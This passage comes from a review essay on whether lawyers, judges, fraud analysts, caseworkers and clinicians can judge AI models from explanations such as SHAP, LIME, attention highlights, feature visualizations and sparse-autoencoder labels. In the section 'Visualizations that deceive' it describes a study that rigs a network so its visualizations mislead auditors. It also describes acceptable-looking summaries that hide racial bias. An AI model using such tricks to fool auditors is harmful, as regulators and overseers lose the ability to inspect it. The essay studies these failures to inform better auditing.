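An artificial case would expose the difference between the explanation and the model, but more data of the same kind would not. If an auditor sets $x_1$ to 1 and $x_2$ to −1, the explanation predicts an output of 1, but the model outputs 0. An output audit that changes only a defendant's recorded race works on the same principle and requires no explanation of the model.

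Real features are rarely identical, but a weaker link is enough. A model without access to race can partly reconstruct it from correlated features, such as a postcode. Let $B_+$ be the model that comes closest to $B$ while using only acceptable features, and let $\epsilon_R$ be the share of cases in which the two disagree. Let $E_+$ be the best acceptable summary of $B_+$, and $\epsilon_A$ the fidelity lost by insisting that this summary be acceptable. If $E$ is the best summary of the original model with no restrictions, then:

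$$L(E_+,B)\;\le\; L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R\;\le\; L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\;\le\; L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

The first and last steps hold because two rules that disagree on a case cannot both agree with a third. Suppose the unrestricted summary is wrong about the model in 1% of cases, $\epsilon_R$ is 1%, and $\epsilon_A$ is 0.5%. A summary that never mentions race will then match the model in at least 96.5% of cases.

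By the same arithmetic, if a court replaced the biased model with the students' favourite summary, about 98% of defendants would get the same classification as before. Much of any racial disparity in the results could remain, even though the rules no longer named race. This is a problem for the students' way of judging, because reading a list of features can show whether a model uses race directly, but finding out how differently it treats groups requires comparing their outcomes.

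### What the students could judge

Nearly all the students who saw the real rules rejected the model, as their earlier answers implied they should. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that domain experts can judge a model's internals, but these internals were unusually easy to read. Each rule used words such as "race" and "felony", whereas a neural network's activations have no labels. The researchers had asked the students beforehand which features a model should not use, which may have made them more alert to race. No group saw the rules of an acceptable model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether students would have approved one.

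The students seem to have checked every list for forbidden features, whether the list was the model itself or a summary of it. That check worked when the list was accurate about race and gender, but failed when someone had removed them from it.

Six of the original 47 students used an interactive version of the summary program instead. They could ask for different summaries, including one showing how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that experts may do better when they choose what to ask, at least when they already suspect the right feature. A lawyer who didn't think of race would have had no reason to request that summary.

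### Accurate details that hide a biased model

An accurate explanation of a model can also mislead. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (July 2026) tested displays whose facts were all true but did not help readers judge whether the model was fair. They use "trust junk", a term from earlier work, for material that makes a model look trustworthy but has no meaningful connection to how it works.

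The participants were 83 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and not a sample of lawyers. One described themselves as a current law student. Each participant judged whether each of eight candidates would pass the bar exam, the test that American law graduates take to qualify. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time.

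All participants saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university that had supposedly developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third group saw those figures too, along with charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. These profiles showed the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped conceal that the model would have failed every Black man.

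The third group followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, the third group followed it 89.3% of the time and the others 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people wrote that something seemed wrong with how the model treated race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the actual rule.

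The experiment is good evidence that extra detail can increase overreliance among lay people. Lawyers might know that a pass rate of about 95% makes the model's accuracy unremarkable, or they might be as impressed by that accuracy as lay people were. Comparing the two experiments can't show which is true, because Lakkaraju and Bastani's students had legal training and also saw a different kind of explanation.

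### Judges' confidence in a rent model

*Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built to suggest how far an Italian court should reduce a business tenant's rent after the Covid-19 lockdowns. For the project, called A.I.A.Co., the researchers generated artificial cases and asked 30 practising judges how much to cut the rent in each. A model trained on 557 of these decisions was off by about 11 percentage points on average.

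The survey had 138 participants with legal backgrounds, about two thirds of them judges, lawyers or legal scholars. They read one artificial case and the model's suggested reduction, then saw the three most influential features according to SHAP. They rated their confidence in the suggestion from 1 to 5 before and after seeing this explanation. Judges' confidence rose markedly, while that of some other groups barely changed.

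Parton and colleagues did not test whether the extra confidence was justified. Participants did not have to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and no comparison group rated the suggestion twice without seeing SHAP scores. The judges also gave the highest ratings on the survey's other questions, including those about how the case was presented, so they may simply have liked the project more. If the model had suggested an absurd reduction, the same scores might have made the judges suspicious or reassured them.

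### Highlighted text and faster reading

Lawyers work mostly with documents, so software for them often highlights the words that influenced a model. One common method uses attention weights, numbers inside some language models that determine how much each input word contributes at a given step. These highlights come from the model's internals, unlike LIME's scores.

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tested two kinds of text highlights with two experienced legal editors at Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal information. The editors, both trained lawyers, checked and corrected AI summaries of what plaintiffs alleged in court cases. Highlights based on the model's attention cut the median time per case from 148 to 83 seconds. Highlights that marked text overlapping with the summary, without using the model's internals, saved almost no time.

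The editors also trusted the summaries more with attention highlights. One said the shading gave the impression that the AI had looked at the whole case, "so even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". An editor did describe using the highlights to correct a summary that presented an insurance dispute as a car accident case. But Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited summaries, so nobody knows whether the faster checks missed more errors. The model did make errors, and in an earlier blind test, editors judged about 75% of its summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by people.

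A larger experiment, reported in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), did measure quality. The researchers asked 206 US law students factual questions about three legal complaints and whether the plaintiff should win each one. Attention highlights from the same model cut the time students needed by about 30% without reducing the quality of their answers. The researchers chose the three complaints from the 58, out of 100, whose AI summaries two attorneys had rated ready to publish. The experiment therefore shows that highlights can speed up reading when the AI has done well, but it did not test whether students could catch bad summaries.

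How the highlights saved time is unclear. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) used scrolling data from the same experiment and found that students spent the same proportion of their time on each part of a complaint with or without highlights. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that they did not skip the unmarked passages, although they may have read everything less carefully.

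The benefit also seems to depend on the task. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) tested attention highlights from a model that predicts legal decisions. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy. Highlights may help people find a fact in a document without helping them decide a case, which is harder.

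### When lawyers examine the model's reasons

Few researchers have asked lawyers whether the words an explanation highlights amount to a legal reason. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did so in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, using a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. They used two methods to extract the fragments of text behind its predictions. MaRC searches for fragments that are enough on their own to preserve the model's prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR chooses among several attribution methods for each case.

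A legal expert read only the extracted fragments from ten cases and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one. The fragments from ISR failed both tests in nine cases, and those from MaRC failed both in seven. Many fragments were meaningless, such as "stated that, based". Yet MaRC did well on automatic measures of faithfulness, where higher scores are better. It scored 0.61 for how well the fragments preserved the prediction and 0.78 for how much removing them weakened it, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for fragments chosen at random.

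In the bail experiment, unfaithful summaries convinced most students, whereas here fragments that mattered to the model made no sense to a lawyer. The model may have relied on legally meaningless text, or the methods may have cut sensible passages into pieces, and the expert could not tell which. With one expert and ten cases, the study offers limited evidence about what lawyers can judge. The faithfulness scores are not a secure standard either, because another automatic test ranked ISR above MaRC.

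An expert on the same court had more success with a different display, a list of words that predicted the court's decisions. To make the list, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, trained simple decision trees to find such words, removed them, and repeated the process to find more. The expert, who was also one of the paper's authors, then sorted the list into legally relevant and spurious words.

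One of the suspicious words was "represented". The dataset included inadmissible cases, which the court rejects on procedural grounds, among the cases without a violation. Almost all the inadmissible cases began with a standard sentence that the other cases lacked, giving the applicant's nationality and legal representation. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation, the neural networks' prediction flipped. Paragraph numbers were another shortcut, because they tended to be lower in inadmissible cases. Removing them from the test documents cut one network's score from 81 to 51 out of 100.

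The researchers ran the tests on the networks and gave the legal expert a short list of ordinary words that they suspected were spurious. The expert identified which words had no legal bearing, and did not have to interpret a network's activations or attention weights. After removing the paragraph numbers, the researchers retrained the model to ignore the spurious words, the country involved and the length of the text. Before these changes, 29.7% of the paragraphs that most influenced the model's predictions were ones a legal expert had marked as relevant, barely more than the 28.2% expected from random choice. Afterwards the figure was 34.5%.

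## Do feature scores help fraud analysts make better decisions?

Fraud detection is a good place to test explanations because researchers can usually find out which transactions were fraudulent. When a shop accepts a stolen card, the card's owner disputes the charge, so researchers can compare analysts' decisions on past transactions with what happened. At a large online shop, a model scores every transaction for its risk of fraud. Software approves the lowest scores and rejects the highest, and analysts review those in between. They may also see a list of the features that raised or lowered each score. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP as close to the default way of producing these lists for one common type of fraud model.

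### How SHAP and LIME score a feature

SHAP's feature scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's score for one transaction and a baseline. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ any group of them. To calculate $v(S)$, software keeps the transaction's real values for the features in $S$, fills in the others with substitutes, such as values from past transactions, and averages the model's scores. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is:

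$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the rise in the score from adding feature $i$ to the group. The fraction weights each group so that $\phi_i$ is the average rise over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model uses only the price of a purchase and the age of the customer's account, and its average score is 10 out of 100. A high price alone raises the score to 30, a new account alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 80. The high price adds 20 points if it is counted first (10 to 30) and 60 if it is counted second (20 to 80), so its Shapley value is the average, 40. The new account adds 10 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is 30. The two values add up to 70, the difference between the score of 80 and the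 average score of 10.

An analyst would see +40 for the price and +30 for the new account. Both numbers are correct, but they don't show that the model gives a very high fraud score only when the two occur together. The analyst might reasonably think that a high price also adds 40 points for a long-standing customer, when it would add only 20.

Calculating Shapley values directly requires $v(S)$ for every group of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of groups. The fraud model in the experiments below had 111 features, so there are more than $10^{33}$ groups. TreeSHAP calculates the exact values in a manageable time by working from the decision trees instead.

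The coefficients in LIME's weighted sum do not have to add up to the difference from a baseline. In the example, LIME would give the least weight to the altered copy with both a low price and an old account, because it differs most from the original. If that copy had no weight, the sum that fits the other three cases would give the price 60 points and the new account 50. For the same model, TreeSHAP would therefore give the two features scores of 40 and 30, while LIME would give them 60 and 50, without either method making a mistake.

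Experts differ in how easy they find feature scores to read. Some participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, thought SHAP plots helped them understand the model. One called them "too difficult for me", and two thought the plots could be misleading.

### The first experiment with three fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or decline past transactions from an online retailer. The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone (200 transactions), then with the model's score as well (200), and finally with the score and an explanation (300 for each of three methods). The methods were TreeSHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a transaction down each decision tree and credits each feature with the change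 in the score at the branches that use it. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

The analysts judged 62.0% of transactions correctly with the data alone, but only 51.0% once they also saw the model's score. With explanations, their accuracy was 56.5% to 59.7%. The explanations appeared to recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but the analysts still did best with the data alone.

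That recovery was not statistically significant, and even the loss was significant only by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.08, with a threshold of 0.10). The researchers also chose a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would see at work. An analyst who expects fraud to be uncommon will approve most transactions, which is sensible on the job but leads to poor accuracy on this sample. With the score alone, the analysts caught only a quarter of the fraud.

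The features analysts saw depended heavily on the explanation method. On average, LIME and TreeSHAP shared only 41% of the six features each listed. LIME's lists were also repetitive, with one feature appearing in 89.7% of them. Someone who used these lists to learn what the model generally relied on would have formed quite different impressions depending on the method.

### The same analysts with a realistic rate of fraud

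Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, brought back the same three analysts and gave them transactions they had not seen. This time 15% were fraudulent, the real rate among transactions sent for review. The analysts could also escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Each arm had 500 transactions.

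The researchers added two placebo arms. In one, the explanation listed features chosen at random from those the model could use. In the other, it listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the card number.

The main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. The researchers consulted the analysts and past data to estimate what each mistake costs. They valued a legitimate $100 sale at $400, because they expected the customer to spend another $300 later. Blocking that sale costs $80, made up of a 50% chance of losing the $100 and a 10% chance of losing the future $300. Letting through a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these figures, where $v_i$ is the value of transaction $i$, the measure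 is:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\sum_{\text{legitimate, blocked}}v_i+3\sum_{\text{fraudulent, approved}}v_i}{4\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}v_i}$$

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 purchases of $100 each, three of them fraudulent. The 17 legitimate sales are worth $6,800. If the analyst blocks two legitimate sales and approves one fraudulent purchase, the decisions are 85% accurate and cost the shop $460, or 6.8% of the possible revenue. Another analyst who blocks no legitimate sales but approves two fraudulent purchases is more accurate, at 90%, but costs the shop more money, at $600 or 8.8%.

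Accuracy would have been an especially misleading measure in this experiment, because approving every transaction would have been right about 85% of the time, a higher rate than the analysts achieved in any arm.

| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Fraud caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
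| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

The score alone made the analysts 28 seconds faster. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer cases, because the times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated case. Adding real explanations slowed the analysts again, to between 58 and 67 seconds. The slowdown was statistically significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter.

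None of the real explanations significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, so this experiment did not reproduce the apparent benefit from the first. Amarasinghe and colleagues also recalculated regret with many other plausible costs for each mistake and still found no significant difference.

The study could still have missed a small effect. Each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and around 40% with real explanations, a difference of seven or eight cases. That difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that explanations helped the analysts find fraud.

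### More confidence from real explanations than from placebos

After each decision, the analysts rated how confident they were. They chose the top rating, "sure", for 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were statistically significant. LIME also had the highest regret, although the differences from the other methods were not significant.

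With the placebos, which showed random or irrelevant features, analysts were about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the information lower than when they had only the transaction data, even though the same data was still on the screen. They evidently noticed that something was wrong with the placebos, but their decisions were about as good as with the real explanations.

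This result is mildly encouraging for audits. A fraud analyst who can tell that the seconds in a timestamp are irrelevant might also notice when a model really relies on them. But the researchers did not ask the analysts to report suspicious features, and the lists of irrelevant features were unusually absurd. A plausible shortcut, such as relying on a delivery company that happened to handle many fraudulent orders one month, would be harder to notice.

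### What three analysts can establish

The three participants were all the fraud analysts available at the organisation, so the experiment provides a good deal of evidence about that team, but three people are too few to show how analysts elsewhere would respond. The researchers assigned transactions to the arms at random, which makes it unlikely that one method got easier cases, but they could not assign different people to different arms. Both experiments used the same three analysts, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

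The comparisons are complicated by the order of the arms, because the analysts always worked with the data alone first, then with the score, then with explanations. Practice may therefore explain some of the time that the score appeared to save. The slowdown with explanations is more convincing, since practice should have made the analysts faster. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they would stop using explanations that made no sense, while another had carefully checked the content of the explanations.

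The analysts were also deciding cases rather than auditing the model. They mainly reviewed transactions with scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, where the model was uncertain. They had no clear verdict to accept or reject, so the experiment cannot measure overreliance directly. Software had automatically approved or rejected most other transactions, so the analysts would rarely have seen the model's confident mistakes, which an auditor would also need to see.

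### A larger test of Shapley values

Feature scores might have failed in these experiments because of how the researchers calculated them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's score, a chart of the four most influential features and short written reasons, or, for comparison, worked without an explanation.

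No version of the feature scores clearly improved participants' accuracy. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%, while the others had smaller effects or none. Participants found one version especially clear, which may be partly because it ignores how the features are related. It fills in each missing feature independently of the others, so it can score combinations that would never occur, such as a newborn with a driving licence.

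Automatic measures of explanation quality, including tests of faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

The study is larger than the earlier two but not a much better test of domain experts. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others already knew about machine learning and Shapley values. The estimates are also consistent with a modest gain or loss in accuracy. Still, the study makes it less likely that the earlier results were disappointing because the researchers chose the wrong one of the common versions of SHAP.

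### Child-protection workers and risk scores

Child-protection workers have to decide quickly which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a display for a model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Thirteen professional screeners tried it on real case descriptions with simulated data, and said the list of feature contributions was helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses. The researchers did not measure whether the screeners' decisions improved.

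One screener noticed that the display showed missing birth dates for two parents as a strong sign of lower risk, which the screener "can't imagine is protective". An auditor could have investigated this as a possible fault in the model or its data. But Zytek and colleagues saw no evidence that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's logic. When screeners disagreed with a score, they tended to disregard it and carry on with the case. They had only minutes for each decision, and thought that a tool for changing features and watching the score respond would be more useful for supervision than during live work.

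Caseworkers can also benefit from a model without seeing an explanation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial involving 4,681 children in Colorado. Teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others, and they got no explanation of why a score was high or low. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and a combined measure of harm was also slightly lower (p = 0.046).

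The teams knew that the model relied mainly on a family's history and could not take the new allegation into account, so they could consider the allegation themselves. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Knowing what a model leaves out may be more useful to a caseworker than a list of feature scores, although the trial did not compare the two. The trial shows that the score was useful, but not whether an explanation would have helped further.

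### Studies in which explanations helped

Researchers have reported better results with other kinds of explanation. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to judge whether computer security alerts were real threats. They were right 65% of the time when shown the AI's confidence, 71% when shown written reasons, and 78% when shown counterfactual explanations, which state what would have led to a different recommendation. They did best, at 82%, when shown both the AI's confidence and written reasons.

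These figures are weak evidence that explanations helped anyone examine a model. Each person judged only four alerts with each display, and no group saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation. The recommendations came from a fixed template and a language model wrote the reasons, so the reasons did not necessarily describe how any model had reached its answer. Rajhans, who works for a security software company, found that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons without questioning them.

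*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a somewhat similar result from a loan-approval experiment, in which counterfactual explanations improved accuracy but feature scores did not. The paper does not describe the participants as credit professionals, so it is uncertain whether loan officers would benefit in the same way.

Asking experts to question an AI's recommendations may also help, whether or not they see feature scores. Tian Lu of Arizona State University found in a field experiment that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do so, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

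People may also use an explanation to reject a model's reasoning on moral grounds. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendations. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A bank that wants its staff to find this kind of bias would therefore have to consider their pay as well as the explanations it gives them.

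## Can people tell what a part of a network responds to?

The units inside a neural network have no names, unlike the features whose scores fraud analysts see, such as the price of a purchase. Before a radiologist could object that a model relies on the wrong unit, somebody would have to work out what that unit responds to and check the description. Researchers test such descriptions by asking people to predict how strongly a new image or text will activate the unit.

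### How software draws what a unit responds to

Some feature visualizations are real images. Others are generated by software through a process called activation maximization. The software starts with random noise and calculates how much the unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then adjusts all the pixels at once, brightening those where this would raise the activation and darkening those where it would lower it, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

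Without further constraints, the result is usually a noisy pattern that means nothing to a person, even though it activates the unit strongly. The software therefore also penalises images that look unnatural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the objective as:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\; \mathcal{L}_v(x)-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

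Here $\mathcal{L}_v(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the penalty, which might measure how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Many versions also shift or rotate the image slightly between steps so that the result does not depend on the exact position of a few pixels.

A stronger penalty makes the image easier to read, but more of what the person sees then comes from the penalty instead of the network. If a unit responds to fine texture, a penalty on fine detail can remove the texture that an auditor needs to see.

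### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first test of whether these images help people understand units in a network's middle layers. The test used Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs of animals and everyday objects, and a popular visualization method published by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

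The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real photographs, but close to chance with no reference images. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, those familiar with this type of neural network did not do significantly better than lay participants (p = 0.44). This suggests that people can do the task without machine-learning training, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The photographs also showed things that everyone can recognise. Lay people might do much worse with X-rays, where a radiologist's knowledge could matter more than an engineer's.

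Participants did about as well on randomly chosen units as on units selected as easy to interpret, so the result does not depend on a few hand-picked examples. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task as easy as possible by testing only photographs that activated a unit extremely strongly or weakly.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Someone can choose the right photograph without knowing what in it activates the unit. They might not know whether the unit responds to a dog's eyes or its whole face, for example, because a photograph that shows one usually shows the other. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test, given to 323 crowd workers. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a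 square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Workers had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly.

The visualizations helped workers only a little. Workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, about the same with real photographs, and 60% with no reference images. A simple rule that used no information about the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, was right 63% of the time.

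Two of the researchers, who had designed the task and knew the network well, also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers. A lack of training therefore explains little of the workers' difficulty.

Fel and colleagues tried to produce clearer images with a method called MACO. Software can describe any picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which matter more for recognising objects. The researchers analysed the answers of 174 people in a similar covering task, after excluding another 17 who had done significantly worse than chance.

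MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a right answer, or slightly more than doubled them, compared with no visualization. Doubling the odds would take someone from being right 60% of the time to 75%. Images from the older method had no clear effect.

This is the best result for synthetic images, but it comes from the easiest units to name. Every unit was in the output layer and stood for a category such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so it already had a label. No group saw real photographs for comparison. The researchers had also changed where they placed the squares, because in a pilot test people with no visualization were right 83% of the time.

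### Newer networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that none of the nine networks they tested was easier to read than Inception V1, which was almost a decade old, and that the newest designs were slightly harder. They were testing whether larger networks are easier to read, as they might be if they had enough units for each one to respond to a single thing. More than 1,900 crowd workers did the task of choosing between two photographs, covering 767 units. With real photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time. The largest network had 89 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the study is only indirect evidence about those.

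The researchers then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These are still unusually strong examples, since only about 10,000 in a collection of a million photographs would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy nevertheless fell sharply when the references were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Units that were easy to interpret in the first test were not reliably easy in this one.

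This is a serious problem for an audit because an X-ray that a model misreads may not be among the few that activate a unit most strongly. A description of the unit based on those few may therefore not apply to the misread X-ray.

### Visualizations that deceive

A developer can also make a visualization show something unrelated to what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this with a unit that responds to feathers. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, which is easy because activation maximization starts from noise. When the input is a photograph, the altered unit copies the original feather unit, so it still detects feathers. When the input is a synthetic image, it copies a unit that responds to doughnuts, so its visualization shows a doughnut.

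Geirhos and colleagues made similar changes to every unit in the network's last layer, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An auditor who checked only the network's outputs would be unlikely to notice the difference. They conclude that auditors who did not train the model, such as regulators, cannot rely on feature visualization. They do not know whether anyone would attempt this deception in practice.

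They also found a problem in an unaltered network, Inception V1. If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In roughly the first two thirds of Inception V1's layers, the activations for a category's synthetic images were about as unlike those for photographs of that category as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity increased only in the later layers.

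Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Activation maximization looks for the input that gives the highest activation, but the highest point of a function says little about the rest of it. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$. Someone who always guesses the midpoint will never be wrong by more than half that range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of reading the visualizations can guarantee better for neural networks in general. Let $D(x)$ be the activation that a person predicts for input $x$ after seeing the images that activate a unit most and least. For any method of prediction, there is a unit $f'$ with exactly the same two images and the same highest and lowest values, for which:

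$$\max_x |f'(x)-D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

If activations range from 0 to 10, the largest error can therefore be 5 or more, however skilled the person is. This is a worst-case result, so it does not contradict the experiments in which people beat chance. It does mean that an auditor cannot tell from the two images alone whether they are a reliable guide to how a unit responds.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

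A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use a basic version, which takes a list of activations $x$ and calculates a longer list of feature strengths $z$:

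$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activations from the features, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The weights $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training, which minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

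The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, so training favors an autoencoder that uses only a few features at a time.

Suppose a medical model has just two units, and the autoencoder has three features: "heart disease" with direction (1, 0), "infants" with direction (0, 1), and "heart defects in infants" with direction (0.6, 0.8). A text produces activations of (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly from the first two features, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a strength of 2. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the third feature alone.

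The features still have no names. Researchers usually collect the texts or images that activate a feature most strongly, often with a few that do not activate it, and ask an AI model to describe what the activating ones have in common. To test the description, they ask an AI model to use it to predict which other inputs will activate the feature. An autoencoder can have thousands of features, so asking people to name and test them all would be slow and expensive.

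### Five medical experts and 30 features

Medical experts have also tested labels of this kind. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied a system that finds passages in the medical literature to answer a question. A language model turns each question and passage into 1,024 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder turns those into 3,072 features, at most 64 of which can be active at once. The system ranks the passages by how closely their features match the question's.

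Five clinicians read a passage and an AI-written description of a feature, then rated from 1 to 4 whether the passage would activate the feature. Of the 30 passages, 15 activated the feature described. The experts' average ratings were right for 27 passages, and the other three activated the feature when the experts expected they would not. The AUROC was 0.92, which means the experts would rate a random activating passage higher than a random non-activating one about 92% of the time.

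This is the most direct evidence that domain experts can understand labelled features inside a model. However, Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the experts saw labels only from the top 2.5% of about 2,379 scored features. Across all the scored features, an AI model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the real activations. The experts' correlation was 0.81, but this doesn't show that they were better judges than the AI model, because they had much better labels.

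The test also left out most borderline cases. A passage counted as activating a feature only if that feature was among the passage's 20 strongest, and as not activating it only if the feature was completely inactive. The study had no lay group, so it can't show whether medical knowledge helped. Someone with no medical training could probably guess that a passage about bone grafts would activate a feature labelled "bone".

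### AI models in place of medical experts

Researchers who apply sparse autoencoders to medical images have mostly used AI models as judges. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on the activations that 909,873 CT and MRI images produced in two image models. They selected the 100 features from each model that seemed most consistently tied to particular organs. MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, described each feature based on the images that activated it most strongly. In a separate run, MedGemma used the same images to rank that description against four written for other features.

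The judge ranked the right description first for 70 of the 100 features from one image model and 83 from the other, compared with the 20 expected by chance. But the judge saw the same images the descriptions were based on, so the test didn't measure whether the descriptions would fit new images. The dataset also excluded diseased patients, so it can't show whether the descriptions would distinguish one disease from another. Wesp and colleagues call evaluation by experts a key next step.

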